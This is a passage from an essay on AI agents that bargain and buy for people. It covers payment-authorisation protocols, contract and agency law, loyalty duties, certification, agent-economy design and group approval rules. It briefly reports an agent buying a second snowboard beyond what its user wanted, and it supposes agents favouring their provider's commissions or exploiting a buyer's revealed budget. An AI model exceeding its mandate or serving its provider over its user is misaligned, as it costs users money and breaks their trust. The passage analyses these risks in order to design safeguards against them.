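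AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* covers purchases that the user approves in person and purchases that the agent makes alone. For purchases the agent makes alone, the user first signs a set of constraints, such as "running shoes, size 42, up to $120, by Friday", on a screen that must run on ordinary code, without a language model. The agent then fills a basket, and the shop signs its exact contents and price. The agent signs for that basket with its own key and presents the user's constraints as proof of authority. The shop checks the items, and the company holding the user's payment details checks the payment. Signed receipts record whether each step succeeded. The agent may not present another such authorisation until it receives a rejection for the previous one, which stops it from using the same permission for several purchases.

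The agent must also reveal only the constraints the checker needs, because sellers' agents raised their prices when they learned a buyer's budget.

UCP's *AP2 Mandates* sets out where AP2's signed authorisations go in the messages of the Universal Commerce Protocol, which handles checkouts between shops and agents. The platform's signature covers the shop's, so neither party can alter the terms afterwards without detection. The Model Context Protocol, which connects models to outside tools and data, gives much weaker protection. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that it treats authorisation as optional. Where developers include it, it gives an app limited access to an account but doesn't record the deal the user wanted.

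AP2 would not yet be enough for Maya, since it doesn't cover bargaining. Developers can add new constraints, but each needs a procedure for checking it. A rent ceiling is easy to check, while "a landlord who does repairs promptly" is hard. The specification also leaves open how the parties should settle a dispute once they have the evidence. A signature shows what someone allowed, but they may still have overlooked something. The Project Deal participant whose agent bought him a second snowboard could have signed a valid authorisation to buy a snowboard.

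### When an agent's deal binds its principal

American law recognises contracts between programs. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted, two electronic agents can form a contract even if nobody reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule, which applies only if the law attributes the agent's action to the person it would bind. If Maya's agent signs the $1,760 lease, the lease probably binds her.

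It is less clear what happens when an agent goes too far. Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic’s AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment* discusses whether a brief interview authorises each deal that follows, and suggests that the agent that bought the snowboard arguably exceeded its mandate. It seems more likely that the agent stayed within a badly written mandate, in which case the buyer should bear the loss.

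Suppose instead that Maya's agent signs at $1,990. A principal can be liable for a representative who only appeared to have authority, so the landlord might still hold her to it. A signed mandate that the landlord could check would weaken that claim. The 1999 Act helps people who make a mistake while dealing with somebody else's program, if it gave them no chance to correct the mistake. Someone whose own agent makes the mistake has to rely on general contract law.

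The European Union has no general rule on when an AI agent's deal binds its principal. Its E-Commerce Directive of 2000 requires member states to allow electronic contracts, but whether an agent's act counts as its principal's depends on national law. The French Civil Code has had rules on mandates since 1804. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place, mais qui fixe les règles* explains that a representative may not act outside the mandate, but that it is uncertain whether these rules fit an AI agent, because it is not a person.

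European consumers can usually cancel an online purchase from a business within 14 days without giving a reason. That would let someone return a second snowboard to a shop, but the right doesn't cover purchases from private sellers or home leases.

Some existing law covers contracts made by AI agents, so Anthropic overstated the gap when it wrote after Project Deal that legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet". The law is less developed on what the company behind an agent owes its user. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that American state laws and the EU's AI Act mostly regulate listed uses, such as hiring or insurance. An agent that picks a more expensive product because its provider earns a commission can fall outside these rules.

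They propose a duty of loyalty for both the company that trains a model and the company that offers the agent, especially in areas such as finance and health. They argue that disclosing a commission is not enough because users rarely see the options an agent rejected. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, proposed in June 2026 and still a discussion draft, would require providers to register with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, and ban agents from benefiting their provider at the user's expense.

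### Negotiating norms and certification

A duty of loyalty would protect Maya from her own agent's provider, but it wouldn't settle how her agent should treat the landlord. In October 2026 the Financial Times reported, in *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals*, that Anthropic was working on this problem. According to NDTV Profit's summary of the report, two unnamed people familiar with the company's thinking said Anthropic was asking law firms how lawyers represent a client while still respecting a fair outcome. The company was also considering how often agents should check back with their users.

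Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön* reports that Anthropic was considering how to make an agent suitably suspicious of other agents without making it "paranoid". One person close to the company said it had explored having users sign a document confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Anthropic declined to comment, so these are reported ideas, not announced policy.

Lawyers are a useful model because their rules treat loyalty to a client and honesty toward the other side as separate duties. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid false statements of material fact to the other side, but a claim about the price a client would accept usually doesn't count as one. Under the same rules, Maya's agent could say that she hopes to pay no more than $1,700, but couldn't invent a rival apartment.

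If agents were expected to care about the other side too, the people they represent might lose little. Realtid reports that in Project Swap, agents told to be ruthless scored only 0.02 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than agents that also tried to get everyone a book they liked. But Clubic reports that the cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often. People might mind a worse result more when the agent is negotiating a salary.

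Realtid reports that Anthropic's researchers compared agents with human representatives in the same study. American stockbrokers must seek the best available price for a client, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that AI agents may need equivalent certification, plus a test of whether they have understood their clients.

Both ideas are harder to apply to bargaining than to share trading, because a share has a public price, while nobody knows the best available price for a particular used bicycle. Examiners could test agents in simulated markets where they set the values themselves, but an agent's results depend partly on which model it bargains against. A certificate would also need renewing whenever the provider changed the agent's model.

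A short test of understanding needs a high pass mark to screen out agents that guess. Suppose an agent and its client both rank ten options, which form 45 pairs. The pass mark would have to be 33 pairs in the same order (73%) to keep the pass rate from random guessing below 5%. The average agent in Project Swap matched 61% after its five-minute interview, so most would have failed. A longer test could use a lower pass mark, but it would take up more of the client's time.

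### Rules for a whole market

Certifying each agent doesn't certify how thousands of them will interact. Baronchelli draws on Thomas Hobbes, who called a person the "author" of what a representative does on their authority. Every deal an agent makes within its mandate has an author, but the going prices and standard terms that emerge from all the deals do not. He gives the example of two Amazon booksellers whose pricing programs reacted to each other in 2011 until a biology book was priced at about $23.7 million.

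In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, propose deliberately designing the linked digital markets in which agents trade with one another, which they call a "sandbox economy". They expect one to emerge unplanned, with few barriers between it and the human economy, so a crash among agents could quickly spread. A separate currency for agents would be a partial barrier. Agents would still have to buy real things, so people would need to oversee the exchange between agent credits and ordinary money. This is hard to arrange because no single company controls how separate the two economies are.

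A separate currency could also make bargaining fairer. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user the same number of credits, which the users' agents would use to bid for shared resources such as computing power. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whose "envy test" is met if no one would prefer another person's purchases and leftover credits to their own.

Suppose the two departments have 100 credits each. Department A still puts 70 of its points on the laboratory hours and 30 on the money, but Department B now puts 60 on the hours and 40 on the money. Both value the hours more than the money, so the price of the hours rises to 120 credits for all of them, against 80 for all the money. A's agent buys five sixths of the hours, and B's agent buys the rest and all the money. Neither department envies the other, because A gets about 58 points from its own purchases and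 would get about 42 from B's, while B would get 50 from either.

The largest possible total is 110 points, reached when A gets all the hours and B gets all the money, so fairness lowers the pair's total by less than 2 points here. Economists call this loss the price of fairness, and it can be much larger.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that giving agents equal credits doesn't make them equal, since a stronger agent may bid more cleverly. People without an agent would also get nothing unless the designers added something for them. If users could freely buy credits with money, the richest would soon have the most.

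Baronchelli asks who should have power over such a market. He thinks a few platforms are more likely to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them, than a single sovereign is to emerge, which was Hobbes's answer to disorder. He prefers to divide the powers among different institutions, as financial markets do. His test is whether someone harmed by an outcome many agents produced can reach anybody with the authority to fix it.

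Suppose every agent in Maya's city now accepts a $300 "processing fee" from tenants. Her agent stayed within its limits and the landlord didn't lie, so a complaint against either would probably fail. She would need one body that can set rules on fees, another that can collect records from several platforms, and a tribunal that can order refunds. If one platform held all three powers and took a share of the fee, it would be ruling on its own income. Separate bodies could blame one another, however. Few people would pursue $300 alone, so tenants would also need a way to complain together.

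### When a group has to approve a deal

Responsibility is also harder to assign when an agreement covers a whole group. Suppose the agents of ten residents have negotiated a shared heating contract. Five residents approve it, one objects and four don't reply.

| Rule | Result | Speed | Power of a holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every member must approve | Fails | Waits for the slowest member | Anyone can block the deal or demand a price for approving |
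| More than half of all members must approve | Fails by one vote | Waits for six approvals | Small, if others will approve |
| The deal passes by default unless three members object within a week | Passes | One week at most | Small, unless others join in |

If each resident has a 7 in 8 chance of replying within three days, there is only a 26% chance that all ten will reply by then, but a more than 99% chance that at least six will. Requiring unanimity also gives the last person to sign a strong bargaining position. If the contract saves each resident $100 a year and nine have approved it, the tenth could demand almost $900 of the others' savings. A majority can go ahead without that person, but it can also approve a deal that harms the minority, as every deal that passed by majority in Ali's experiments did.

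Default approval is the fastest rule for a group that rarely answers, but it counts people who never saw the notice as agreeing. Agents could help by reading every notice and objecting when a deal falls below their principal's reservation value. This protects an absent member only if the agent knows that value and enough other members also object.

A deadline may affect who has influence as much as the voting rule does. Science X's *Do all groups drift toward rule by the few?* describes simulations by researchers at the University of California, Merced, of groups with 500 members. Over generations, a few persuasive leaders came to dominate when the researchers rewarded fast decisions, while influence stayed more equal when they rewarded slow ones. This happened under both unanimity and majority voting. Because the members were simulated and the change took generations, the result is weak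 evidence about a single vote, but it gives a group some reason not to rush its approval just because its agents finished negotiating in seconds.

A group could also use majority voting but give a veto to any member whom the deal would leave worse off than no deal. In the heating example, a resident whose bills would rise could refuse, but one who would save $100 couldn't block the deal to get more. However, only the resident, or their agent, knows how much they would really gain or lose, and anyone who could profit from a veto has a reason to claim a loss. The group would therefore need evidence, such as last year's heating bills, before it accepted the claim.
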